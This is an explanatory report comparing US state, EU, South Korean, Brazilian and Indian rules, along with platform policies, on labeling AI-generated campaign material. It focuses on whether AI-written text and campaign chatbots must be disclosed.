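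A campaign could break Oregon's law by mistake. Someone must have manipulated the image intentionally, but the statute does not require that the campaign knew about it. A staffer who finds a realistic fake online and puts it in an ad could therefore expose the campaign to a penalty. Arizona's law applies only if the distributor knows that the media is a deceptive and fraudulent deepfake. According to MultiState, some other states also hold distributors liable if they should have known.

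AB 502 requires malice, which in this law means knowing that the content is false or recklessly disregarding the truth. It does not require ill will toward the candidate. The person suing must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

Maryland's ban has even more conditions: the person must act knowingly or recklessly, use the deepfake to produce materially false information, and intend a result such as influencing a voting decision. The law also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, but does not define that harm. Langehennig notes that misleading voters about a candidate is not automatically a violation. The ban is not limited to a period around an election and allows long prison terms, but it may be harder to enforce than Oregon's simple labeling rule.

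MultiState found that most states whose laws apply only within a set window before an election chose 90 days, although Montana uses 60 for certain elections. California's legislature justified the 30-day window in AB 502 by arguing that voters start to focus on elections in the final weeks. A short window also restricts less speech, but a fake released in August could spread for weeks before the law applied to it. AB 502 also protects election officials and voting equipment for 38 days after the vote, because false footage of a ballot count can undermine trust in the result.

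States differ in what they require labels to disclose. Under Vermont's law, the label must state that digital technology produced or altered the media and that the events shown never happened, according to State and Federal Communications (2026). California's AB 2355 uses the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", which don't indicate whether the events took place. The California wording could sensibly appear on a fundraising letter, but Vermont's would make no sense on a letter that only asks for money, because such a letter depicts no event.

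AB 502 requires the label to be in Arial Regular. On a video, the label must stay on screen throughout, in type at least 4% of the display's height or width, whichever is less. On a standard high-definition video, which is 1,080 pixels high, the letters must be at least about 43 pixels tall. A mailer needs 14-point type, and a yard sign needs type at least 5% of its height. An audio ad must include a spoken notice at the beginning and end, and every two minutes if it is longer than two minutes.

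AB 2839 required the label to be at least as large as the largest other text in the ad. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute complained that a label of that size would not fit on its client's videos. The new rules avoid this problem by basing the label's size on the size of the screen or page.

Colorado requires a second label in the file's metadata, the machine-readable information stored with an image or recording. MultiState reports that this label must include the disclosure statement, the tool that made the deepfake, and the date and time it was created. Kuckuk lists a similar requirement in Utah, and Wiley lists one in Washington. This data is more useful to a reporter who obtains the file than to someone who sees the ad on television.

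Most of these laws exempt satire, but in different ways. Oregon exempts all satire and parody, as well as impersonators who use no technology. California's AB 502 exempts content that a reasonable person would understand as satire or that is labeled as satire. California also exempts minor edits, such as changing a photo's brightness or removing background noise. Without such an exemption, a campaign that cleaned up the audio of a real speech could have to add a label that made voters doubt the speech.

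News organizations can show a deepfake in their reporting, usually on the condition that they tell the audience about it. In Oregon, a broadcaster must acknowledge questions about the footage's authenticity. Oregon also exempts stations and websites that a campaign pays to run its ad. California exempts a paid station only if the station gave the advertiser its rules on deepfakes, or if federal law requires the station to air the ad or forbids it to censor the ad. Both states protect online platforms from liability under these statutes. In practice, the duty to comply falls on the campaign or whoever else makes and distributes the ad.

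States also differ in who enforces these laws. In Oregon, the secretary of state can ask a court to stop an unlabeled ad without proving that it injured anyone. The attorney general handles cases involving the secretary's office or a race for it. Voters can file complaints but cannot sue under the statute. AB 502 relies more on private lawsuits. The person depicted, a candidate or committee in the election, or an election official can seek a court order or damages, and a plaintiff who wins a court order also recovers attorney's fees. Arizona's separate law on digital impersonation also lets candidates sue, but often only for a court's declaration that the content is fake.

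Kuckuk notes that Colorado's fines rise with the amount the sponsor spent to promote the deepfake. In Louisiana, leaving out a required warning can lead to a fine of up to $2,000, two years in prison or both if the ad damaged a candidate's reputation or deceived voters. A separate Louisiana law from May 2026 requires campaign calls that copy a public figure's voice to disclose at the start that they use AI. The state ethics board can fine violators up to $2,500 the first time and $5,000 after that.

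In Maryland, only the state can enforce the deepfake ban. Anyone convicted faces up to five years in prison, a $5,000 fine or both. The state also requires its top election administrator to publish corrections after credible reports of misinformation about voting procedures, results or rights. This duty applies however the false statement was made, so it could cover a chatbot's text message with the wrong voting date. The administrator can ask a court to order such misinformation removed, except from online services that host other people's posts.

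## Do any US rules cover written words?

New York and North Dakota both list text in their laws on AI in campaign material, but other conditions in each law exclude almost all writing. Neither state requires a label on an ordinary fundraising email written by ChatGPT. California has a separate law on bots that pretend to be people, which can apply to a chatbot's written replies, but only if the person using the bot intends to deceive. Most other states define the covered media in a way that excludes writing.

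### Definitions limited to pictures and sound

Washington's 2023 law is typical. It covers "an image, an audio recording, or a video recording" that someone has manipulated to create a realistic but false depiction of a person's appearance, speech or conduct. *Use of AI in Elections* (Power, 2024), which collects sample definitions for Montana legislators, includes both the Washington text and a nearly identical model law from Public Citizen. A legislature that starts from a model like this leaves out text without having to discuss it.

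Wisconsin's definition is narrower, covering audio or video content substantially produced by generative AI, according to Skadden's *Tennessee Law Addresses Proliferation of Deepfakes* (2024). The definition seems to leave out even still pictures.

Minnesota's definition is worded more broadly but probably does not cover a quotation that a model invents. After listing recordings and photographs, it adds "any technological representation of speech or conduct substantially derivative thereof". An invented quotation is arguably a representation of speech, but "derivative thereof" limits the phrase to material derived from the listed recordings and photographs, and an invented quotation is not. The definition might cover a doctored transcript of a real speech.

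### Florida's "other digital content"

The Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2024-126* (2024) applies to political ads that contain "images, video, audio, graphics, or other digital content" made with generative AI. An email is digital content in the everyday sense, and the statute's definition of generative AI lists text among its outputs. A lawyer could therefore argue that the law covers AI-written text.

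The bill's history, however, suggests that the law does not cover text. As filed, the Florida House of Representatives' *HB 919* (2024) listed "text" as covered content. The committee version, the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 919* (2024), replaced "text" with "graphics" and limited the label requirement to content made with intent to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. Courts are reluctant to read a word back into a statute after legislators have removed it.

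Even if Florida's law covers text, the content must appear to show "a real person performing an action that did not actually occur". A request for money doesn't do that, but a false written account of a candidate taking a bribe might, if a court accepts that writing can "depict" someone. Leaving out a required label is a first-degree misdemeanor, and courts often resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

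The Colorado General Assembly (2024) bill is also somewhat unclear about whether it covers written words. Its findings refer to "image, audio, video, and multimedia content". "Multimedia" suggests words combined with pictures or sound, so it is a weak basis for covering a text-only email.

### How North Dakota's text label shrank

North Dakota came close to requiring a label on AI-written text. A bill introduced in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025) covered any political message with text created "in whole or in part" by AI, so a mailer with one sentence from ChatGPT would have needed the label.

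Tech ND, a technology trade group, testified against the bill at its first hearing, according to the North Dakota House Government and Veterans Affairs Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025). A week later the sponsor, Representative Jonathan Warrey, brought an amendment. Erika White, the state election director, told senators that the new wording came from work with Warrey and Tech ND and was meant to keep the requirement narrow, excluding tools such as grammar and spelling checkers. Both chambers then passed the bill with no votes against it.

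The final law, North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025), still lists text. But it applies only if a campaign used AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human", and it exempts content "solely using artificial intelligence for text generation". A plain written message seems unlikely to meet the first condition. A campaign that uses AI to imitate a politician's appearance or voice needs the label, whether a person or AI wrote the script.

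Tennessee legislators also considered a draft bill in the 2023–24 session, the Tennessee General Assembly's *SB2386*, that included text in its definition of synthetic media and would have required a notice that AI had helped create the message. The law that took effect in July 2026 requires labels on deepfake audio and video of candidates, according to PolicyRisk's *Tennessee HB 1513*. The audio label reads, "This communication contains fake content impersonating speech that did not occur."

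### New York's definition

New York's law comes closest to covering writing. Section 14-106 of the state's Election Law, published as the New York State Senate's *Political communication*, requires campaigns and others to disclose materially deceptive media in political communications. It defines this as "any image, video, audio, text, or any technological representation of speech or conduct" that meets three tests:

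1. Someone created or modified it with AI, other software or some other technology.
2. It depicts something that did not happen, or significantly alters something that did.
3. It is convincing enough to be "visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality to a reasonable person".

An honest AI-written fundraising email meets the first test but not the second, because it depicts no false event. Suppose instead that the email falsely quotes a candidate, Tom Reed, as telling donors he would close the county hospital. It now arguably meets the second test too, but the third is still a problem, because a false sentence looks the same as a true one and imitates no real object.

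A forged document, by contrast, could meet all three tests. A fake screenshot of Reed's text messages can look exactly like a real phone screen while showing a conversation that never took place. A campaign could also fabricate a court transcript with line numbers and a stamp, or a letter on Reed's letterhead in which he quits the race. The campaign would not have to use AI to meet the tests, since an ordinary photo editor is also software.

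However, a screenshot already counts as an image, so the word "text" matters only for forgeries made entirely of typed characters, such as a false transcript pasted into an email. It is debatable whether a reasonable person would find such a transcript "visually" indistinguishable from reality.

The required label weakens the argument that the statute covers plain text. On visual media, it must read "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated". A campaign can truthfully call the fake screenshot an image, but none of the three words fits the pasted transcript. A court could conclude that legislators were not thinking of plain text when they wrote the rule. The statute also lets a candidate sue if their "voice or likeness" appears in the media, but a typed transcript contains no voice and probably no likeness.

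The disclosure duty applies only to people with actual knowledge that the media is materially deceptive. Language models sometimes invent quotations. If an aide pastes an invented quotation into an email without checking it, the campaign has no duty to disclose it, even if a court would otherwise treat the email as covered.

The law doesn't define "political communication". A legal commentary, Mondaq's *NY law amended to restrict AI deceptive practices in elections*, says people generally understand the term to include print, digital and audio ads, flyers, brochures and other printed matter. Another part of section 14-106 explicitly mentions emails and text messages, requiring committees to file copies of paid statements they send that way to 500 or more members of the public. Election officials must keep the copies for a year. Researchers can study these filings, but they don't show whether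 a model wrote the words and probably wouldn't include a chatbot's conversations with individual voters.

New York does not ban AI in campaign ads but requires disclosure, according to *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads* (Hughes, 2026), a report on a dispute over videos in the governor's race. In January 2026, a budget bill before the New York State Assembly proposed new rules on deceptive media made without a person's consent and used before an election. The summary of the final budget in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 9005* (2026) does not include those rules.

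Two other bills would add bans and keep the word "text" in the definition. The New York State Assembly's *A. 10715* (2026) would prohibit people from knowingly distributing such media during the election season to influence the result, unless the depicted person has consented in writing. The New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the election law, in relation to political communication* (2026) would prohibit it all year and remove the labeling option. It would also add a fine of up to $10,000 per offense, plus three times what the offender spent on the media. Whether a pasted transcript counts would matter much more under this bill, because a campaign could no longer comply by adding a label.

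### California's label for political ads

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024) requires a label only on ads with an AI-generated or altered "image, audio, or video," so an email that contains only words does not need one, even if AI wrote all of them. The bill also defines when "any image, audio, video, or other media" counts as generated or substantially altered by AI. "Other media" could include text, but the label requirement does not use that phrase.

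The image or recording must also be either entirely AI-generated and likely to be mistaken for authentic by a reasonable person, or so altered by AI that a reasonable person would understand it in a fundamentally different way from the original. Cropping a photo or adjusting its colors doesn't count. A realistic screenshot of fake messages would need the label if AI generated the image, but the same messages typed into an email would not.

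The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2355* (2024) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have made the sponsor specify on the label whether AI had produced an image, a video or audio. The final label describes the whole ad as generated or substantially altered by AI. If an aide writes an email and adds one realistic AI-generated photo, the label may lead readers to think that a machine wrote the email. Yet an email written entirely by a model needs no label if its photo is real.

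In an email, the label must appear at the top or bottom in at least 8-point type. If a committee leaves it out, the Fair Political Practices Commission, California's campaign finance regulator, can seek a court order against the committee or impose a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, but a violation is not a misdemeanor.

### California's law on undisclosed bots

Since July 2019, California has also had a law against some bots that hide what they are. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person breaks the election part of the law by using a bot to communicate online with someone in California if the person:

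- intends to mislead the other party about the bot's artificial identity;
- does so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication; and
- aims to influence a vote.

Anyone who uses a bot is not liable if they clearly and conspicuously disclose that it is a bot. This identity disclosure applies to written words as well as spoken ones. A campaign does not have to disclose that a model drafted a message if a person sends it.

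California's law defines a bot as an automated online account for which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are not the result of a person, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). If campaign staff review and send every reply, the account probably isn't a bot. A texting program is harder to classify if a person sends the first message and a model writes the rest. It is also unclear whether an ordinary phone text counts as communicating "online".

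The requirement of deception about content is a larger obstacle. Suppose a bot calls itself Katie, claims to be a volunteer, and accurately describes a candidate's voting record. The campaign has lied about the bot's identity but not about the candidate. A prosecutor could argue that "I'm a volunteer" is part of the content. The campaign would answer that this reading makes the content requirement redundant, since every bot that hides its identity would then meet it. The campaign's reading fits the statute better, because legislators listed deception about identity and deception about content separately.

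Schwartz (2019) wrote that practitioners would quickly see "a number of significant limitations" in California's bot law. Cooley's *California regulates online bots* pointed out that the law does not require people to disclose that a bot is not human. Disclosure only protects them from liability for deception. The law also exempts companies that provide online platforms.

Section 17941 sets no penalty and doesn't say who should enforce it. There appears to be no public record of its use against a campaign. Two Democratic legislators tried to strengthen it with *California AB 410* (2025), which would have kept the existing ban and added a duty for anyone who uses a bot "to autonomously communicate with another". The bill passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee kept it from advancing in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

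### Four messages from one campaign

Suppose Maria Lopez is running for state senate against Tom Reed, and her campaign committee sends out four messages:

1. An aide sends supporters a fundraising text that a model drafted. Everything in it is true.
2. An aide sends another AI-drafted text, which quotes Reed as saying "I'd close the county hospital tomorrow." The campaign knows that Reed never said it.
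3. An automated account on a social network chats with voters as Katie, a volunteer. Its answers about Lopez are accurate.
4. A radio ad uses a realistic AI clone of Reed's voice to speak the invented sentence about the hospital.

The table shows whether each message would need an AI-use label under the four state laws on campaign material. The last column shows whether the campaign would have to disclose a bot to avoid liability under California's bot law.

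| Message | New York | California AB 2355 | North Dakota | Florida | California bot law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI-drafted text | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI-drafted text with an invented quotation | Probably not | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Chatbot posing as a volunteer | Probably not | No | No | No | Probably not, unless it also deceives voters about content |
| Cloned voice with the same invented quotation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |

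Small changes to the messages would change some of the answers. If the campaign put the hospital quotation in a realistic fake screenshot of Reed's phone, New York would probably require a label, and so would California if AI made the picture. If Katie's account had a realistic AI-generated profile photo, North Dakota's rule on visually impersonating "a human" could apply, since the statute doesn't require the human to be real. Florida's law would still not apply, because it covers only depictions of real people.

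The Florida entry for the cloned voice is "probably" because the law covers a person "performing an action", and a court would have to decide that speaking counts as an action. In California, AB 502 could make the radio ad unlawful during the last 30 days before the election, even with a label.

A recording in a cloned voice can need a label even when the words are true. If Lopez had an AI clone of her own voice read the honest fundraising appeal, North Dakota and California would require a label, and New York probably would too, because the recording depicts her saying something she never said aloud. Florida would not, because the campaign did not intend to injure a candidate. The same appeal sent as a text message would need no label in any of the four states.

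### Is leaving out text a loophole?

The main argument for leaving text out of disclosure rules is that people treat recordings and pictures as proof. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 2355 calls them "powerful evidence of what truly took place". Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, contrasted AI fakes with "mere 'claims' that can be rebutted". A 2025 law review note, *State and Regulatory Agency Approaches to Limiting Deepfakes in Political Advertising*, urges lawmakers to regulate deepfakes rather than all AI-generated content, because realistic fakes are more likely to mislead.

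A law against false statements can cover the invented quotation whether a person or a model made it up, while an AI-use label would not correct it. North Dakota already prohibits political ads that are materially false or misleading if the publisher knows this or recklessly disregards the truth, as Goldberg told the North Dakota House Government and Veterans Affairs Committee. Since August 2025, the state's ban on false information in political ads has also covered text messages, phone calls and social media, according to State and Federal Communications' *North Dakota Legislature Adjourns Sine Die* (2025). The text about the hospital could be illegal in North Dakota even though it would not need an AI label.

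People who see a loophole can point to some of the same California documents. In its letter, Oakland Privacy also warned about AI content that misleads voters about "statistics and other factual material", which often reach voters in writing. The committee's analysis listed text among the kinds of synthetic content that people can hardly tell from the real thing. Yet the bill covered only images, audio and video. A campaign that doesn't want to label a cloned voice can send the invented words as a text instead. The European Union has a rule for some AI-generated text, so it is possible to draft one.

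Florida and North Dakota legislators chose to narrow bills that had listed text, and a reader who doesn't know that a model drafted an honest fundraising email has not been misled about the candidate. The lack of a disclosure rule for such emails is therefore not a loophole. The lack of one for the chatbot is more serious. Voters who chat with Katie wrongly believe they are talking to a person, and one sentence from the campaign would correct them. None of the four state laws on campaign material clearly requires that sentence, the FCC never adopted its proposal on AI-generated texts, and California's bot law probably doesn't apply if Katie's answers are accurate. AB 410 shows that a legislature could regulate the bot without requiring a label on every email that a model helped to write.

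## What do the European Union and other countries require?

The European Union (EU) requires a label on some AI-written text, even if everything in it is true. This requirement is in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since August 2, 2026. It has a large exception for text that a person has checked and taken responsibility for, so an ordinary campaign email will usually need no label. Article 50 also requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. A separate EU law requires political ads to disclose their sponsors and targeting, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Outside the EU, South Korea, Brazil and India have election rules on AI that deal mainly with pictures and sound.

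### Who has duties under Article 50

Article 50 gives some duties to providers and others to deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. If a party drafts its posts with ChatGPT, the party is the deployer and OpenAI is the provider. A party that builds a canvassing chatbot and runs it under its own name is both.

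According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that commissions an ad is not a deployer if it lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI. By the same reasoning, a party that buys a finished leaflet from a consultant may have no labeling duty, while the consultant does. A supporter who posts AI-generated content in a personal capacity has no duty, but a volunteer working under a party's direction is covered by the party's duties. Firms outside the EU must also comply if they direct their output at people in the EU.

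The Commission's guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, so the examples in the guidelines are good evidence of how regulators will read the law but do not settle what it means.

### Telling voters that they are talking to a machine

If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they learn by the first exchange that they are dealing with AI. This is a duty of identity disclosure, and it applies to both written and spoken conversations, even when the bot writes first, as canvassing bots often do. It does not cover automatic replies that follow fixed rules and use no AI.

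The law makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious. The European Commission wants to limit the exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, such as a coding tool available only to professional developers. A campaign bot that texts the general public would probably not qualify, since some of the people it reaches will be elderly or unfamiliar with AI.

A single prominent notice at the start, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", is usually enough. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough. The bot that texted Wisconsin voters in 2026 called itself "a virtual assistant", so its disclosure might be too weak in Europe. The system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks or seems confused about this.

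The Commission goes further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as managing correspondence. It says they should disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If a campaign used such an agent, naming the campaign would be similar to a sponsor disclaimer.

The Article 50 duty doesn't depend on anyone's intent. A chatbot that poses as a volunteer named Katie is probably lawful under California's bot law if its answers about the candidates are accurate, but its provider would be violating Article 50 from the first message. The provider also remains responsible when a campaign rents the bot, so a vendor could not sell a system that hides that it is an AI and leave compliance to the customer.

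This duty does not apply if a model suggests replies and a volunteer reviews and sends them, because the voter is then talking to a person. The Commission warns companies not to avoid it by arguing only that a person could step in. A campaign would therefore be unlikely to avoid the duty by having a volunteer press "send" hundreds of times an hour without reading the messages.

### Machine-readable marks and deepfake labels

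Providers must also mark the output of generative AI, including text, so that software can detect that it came from AI. The reader of a campaign email would not see this mark. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide that independent experts drafted, calls for an invisible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Many fundraising emails are that long, but few text messages are.

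The code allows providers to restrict text watermark detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results may be misleading. An ordinary voter who suspects that a model wrote a party's letter may have no way to check for a watermark. About 190 companies and organizations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Those that have not signed can comply by other means but must show that those means are adequate.

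Text that AI has summarized or substantially rewritten must be marked, but text need not be if AI only corrected its spelling and grammar, slightly polished its style or translated it. A campaign would not have to mark an email that an aide wrote and a model proofread, whereas the broadest of the bills in the US Congress would have required it to disclose the use of AI.

Systems on the market before August 2, 2026, had until December 2 to comply with this requirement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Article 50's other duties took effect in August without a grace period, including the duty to notify people when AI is used to read their emotions or sort them into categories from biometric data.

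The EU's AI Act requires deployers to put a visible or audible label on deepfakes. It limits the term to images, audio and video, so an invented quotation in an email is not a deepfake. The definition is otherwise broader than in most US state laws. According to the European Commission, it covers content that isn't intended to deceive anyone, such as a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates the staff. A candidate who uses an AI clone of their own face to thank volunteers would probably need a label too. The duty applies all year, not just before elections. Satire and art still need a label, but it can be less obtrusive.

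### The label on published text

The disclosure duty for text, which the European Commission's *Article 50* reproduces in full, applies to deployers who publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform people about matters of public interest. It applies even if the text is not false or misleading.

The European Commission considers text published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it. Subscribers count among these people, even if they pay. Private correspondence and messages to a small closed group do not count as published. To count as informing the public, a text must aim to convey knowledge, opinions or facts. The Commission lists politics and democratic processes among matters of public interest.

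The Commission counts conveying opinions as informing the public, which weakens the argument a party could make that it publishes to persuade rather than to inform. An article on why rents are too high, for example, does both. The argument is better for a message that says only "Chip in €10 before midnight", because the duty does not cover very short texts that convey no real knowledge, opinion or fact. Nor does it cover ordinary product advertising, unless the advertising makes claims about matters such as health or consumer safety. The Commission gives no example of a political ad.

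No label is needed if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Correcting the grammar or quickly approving the text is not enough. If a model makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies.

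When a text needs a label, the code of practice calls for an icon or equivalent label with the letters "AI", placed, for example, at the top of the text or near the headline. The EU offers free icons for this. In user tests, people noticed and understood the icons better when the icons included a word such as "modified".

### An email, a post and a chatbot

Suppose a party sends a newsletter about housing to 40,000 subscribers, runs a public social media page and uses a chatbot to canvass voters. The table applies the Commission's guidelines to different versions of these activities, all using text that a language model wrote after August 2, 2026.

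| Message | AI-use label on the text? | Must voters learn they are dealing with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter that an aide fact-checks, with the party taking responsibility | No | No |
| Same newsletter, sent without anyone reading it | Probably | No, if it is a one-way mailing |
| Public post that the party checks and takes responsibility for | No | No |
| Automated account posting political commentary without review | Yes | Only if it also converses with people |
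| Canvassing chatbot that answers each voter privately | No | Yes |
| Replies that a volunteer reviews and sends personally | No | No |

The answer for the newsletter is "probably" because the guidelines do not mention campaign mailings. A list that anyone can join looks like a publication with subscribers. A mailing restricted to party members is closer to a closed group, although a group of 40,000 is large.

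The chatbot's answers need no text label because only one voter sees each of them. The Commission treats a chatbot's news summary for a single user the same way. Voters still learn from the notice at the start of the conversation that they are dealing with AI.

There is a gap between these rules. Suppose a model writes a different letter to each of 40,000 voters, nobody checks the letters before they are sent, and the sending address accepts no replies. The party could argue that each letter is private correspondence, so it has published nothing. The rule on interactive systems wouldn't apply either, because the voters cannot answer. A regulator could reply that 40,000 letters from one campaign are a publication in substance, but the definition depends on how many people can read a given text. If the voters could write back to the model, the rule on interactive systems would apply. The Commission's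 examples of disclosure include an AI label at the top of an email that an AI agent generated.

### Is human review too easy a way out?

The exception for reviewed text addresses the concern that campaigns will send out more AI-written text than their staff check. Article 50 lets a party either review the text or disclose that AI produced it. A party that wants to avoid the label has to have someone check the facts, which probably helps voters more than the label would.

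It is hard to prove whether a text was reviewed. Organizations that sign the code must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures they use for review, but they do not have to document the review of each text. A regulator could therefore find that a party has a sensible policy and still not know whether anyone read a particular newsletter. Readers know even less, because a reviewed text looks the same as one that unlawfully lacks a label.

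The reviewer does not have to be independent, so a party aide who knows the subject can approve an attack on the party's opponent. This is a weakness if the aim is accuracy, but an aide who writes the attack without AI faces no stricter requirement.

National market surveillance authorities, which also police product rules, do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Fines must be proportionate.

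### The EU's separate law on political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) covers who is behind a political message and why a particular person sees it. It has applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply.

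Every political ad must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor, along with anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor. The label must also mention any election the ad concerns and any use of targeting. It includes or points to a longer transparency notice with the amount paid, whether the money came from inside or outside the EU, and how long the ad is due to run. Together, the label and notice disclose much more than the American "paid for by" line.

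Political advertising publishers, meaning those who publish or deliver political ads as a service, must provide the label. This clearly includes a newspaper that sells a page to a party. A party that mails its own newsletter may not have to provide the label because it is not selling a service, even though the definition of political advertising includes in-house activities. Opinions expressed in a personal capacity are not political advertising.

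The European Union allows online political advertising to be targeted using personal data only if the data came from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or religion. It exempts newsletters to members and subscribers only if the sender does not use personal data to select who gets which message. A party that sends everyone the same AI-written newsletter can rely on the exemption. It probably cannot if it has an AI model write one version for young renters and another for retired homeowners, and uses subscribers' data to decide who gets which.

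The regulation requires the notice to disclose the groups targeted, the kinds of personal data used, and whether an AI system helped choose the audience or deliver the ad, with meaningful information about how. The notice does not have to disclose that a model wrote the ad, so a party that replaces its copywriter with ChatGPT and changes nothing else can keep the same wording.

For tailored messages, a targeting notice is more useful than a label about the AI tool used to write them. A retired homeowner would learn from the notice that the party had targeted homeowners and what data it had used to do so.

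Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, suggest the regulation as a better model for persuasive chatbots than Article 50, partly because an AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion in their experiment. They note that the regulation does not govern chatbots. It has no rule written for them, but it defines political advertising to include messages spread "by any means". A vendor that a party pays to text voters could arguably be providing a political advertising service, and would then have to name the sponsor.

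The regulation also bars EU member states from keeping or introducing transparency rules for political advertising that differ from its own, which prevents a patchwork of laws like the American one. A national law requiring a special label on every AI-written political ad would probably conflict with this ban, but advertisers may still add such a label voluntarily.

### South Korea: a ban before elections

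South Korea regulates AI in campaigns through Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act, which took effect in January 2024. In the 90 days before an election, nobody may campaign with AI-generated sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality, even with a label. Outside that period, campaigns can use such material if they label it. Breaking the ban is punishable by up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, about $35,000.

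Article 82-8 of South Korea's election law does not cover written text, so a text chatbot that composed its own answers would not violate it. During the 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk-yeol's campaign used a video avatar called AI Yoon to answer voters' questions. The avatar would now be illegal in the last 90 days before an election, even though staff wrote its answers.

The National Election Commission, which enforces the rule, counted about 10,500 violations during the 2025 presidential election, up from 388 in the parliamentary election a year earlier. In most cases, it asked for the posts to be removed. Some of the increase may have come from the commission searching harder, not from deepfakes becoming more common. The figures also count posts rather than campaigns, so one widely copied video could account for many violations.

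A broader law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to notify users and to label what their systems produce, including text. These duties apply to AI businesses, so a campaign that merely uses a chatbot to draft an email does not have to label the email.

### Brazil: no chatbots posing as candidates

In Brazil, the Superior Electoral Court writes election rules and also judges disputes over them. Before the 2024 municipal elections, it required campaigns to label images and sound that AI had created or altered, and to name the technology used. It also banned deepfakes of a person's face or voice meant to help or harm a candidate, even if the person imitated gives permission. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose their place on the ballot or, if already elected, their office.

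The court also requires campaigns to disclose when they use a chatbot to communicate with people, and it bars the bot from simulating a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. An American product such as IONCandidate, which replies to voters through a "candidate persona", would therefore be hard to use lawfully in Brazil. Under the EU's rules, the same product could operate if voters learned that it was AI.

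In Brazil, an AI-written email that a person sends needs no label, because the general labeling rule applies to images and sounds. The chatbot rule depends on who seems to be speaking, so it can cover written replies without requiring a label on every speech or leaflet that a model helped draft.

### India: large labels and internal records

The Election Commission of India issued its most detailed instructions on AI in October 2025, shortly before the state election in Bihar. Parties and candidates must label AI-generated or altered images, audio and video they use in campaigning. The label must cover at least 10% of the visible area or, for audio, the first 10% of the running time. Parties must also take down unlawful synthetic content within three hours of learning about it.

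These instructions do not cover text-only messages and have no separate rule for chatbots, but they require parties to keep internal records of their AI-generated campaign material, including who made it and when. An investigator with access to these records would not have to rely on detection software. Requiring similar records for text would make the EU's review exception easier to check.

### How the systems treat text

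| Rules | AI-written text | Chatbots | Realistic AI images, audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Label if published on a public matter without human review and editorial responsibility | Must disclose that they are AI | Label, even after human review |
| EU political advertising law | No AI-use label; sponsor and targeting notices | No specific rule | Same notices as for text |
| South Korea's election law | Not covered | Covered only if they use realistic AI sound or images | Banned for 90 days before a vote; label at other times |
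| Brazil's election rules | No general label | Must disclose AI; may not pose as a real person | Deepfakes banned; label on other synthetic media |
| India's election instructions | Not covered | No specific rule | Label |

Of these laws, only the AI Act requires deployers to label AI-written text as such. A person's review can exempt an article from this requirement, but not a deepfake. This difference makes sense if the problem with a deepfake is that people take it as proof, because a cloned voice is still a false recording even if an aide has carefully checked the script. South Korea's and India's rules don't cover text at all. The EU's political advertising law treats all media alike, since a sponsor can conceal its identity as easily in a leaflet as in a video.

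## What do platforms and AI companies require?

Google, Meta, TikTok and X do not require campaigns to disclose AI-written text in ads. Google and Meta require disclosure only for realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. TikTok does not accept political ads, and X has no AI rule for them. Some companies that make language models are stricter about text. OpenAI prohibits campaigns from using ChatGPT to write mass emails and text messages, even if they disclose it.

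These rules are company policies, not laws. A company can change them at any time, and a campaign that breaks them risks losing an ad or an account rather than being fined. California tried to impose duties on platforms by law with AB 2655, but the law failed in court against X and Rumble.

### Political ads

Before running election ads on Google or YouTube in the United States, an advertiser must verify its identity. Google's *Political content* policy also requires the advertiser to tick a box if an ad contains synthetic or altered images, video or audio that give a false but realistic picture of people or events. The advertiser does not have to disclose cropping or color correction. When the box is ticked, Google adds a disclosure notice to some formats, including ads that play during a video. For other formats, the advertiser must write its own, such as "This image does not depict real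 events."

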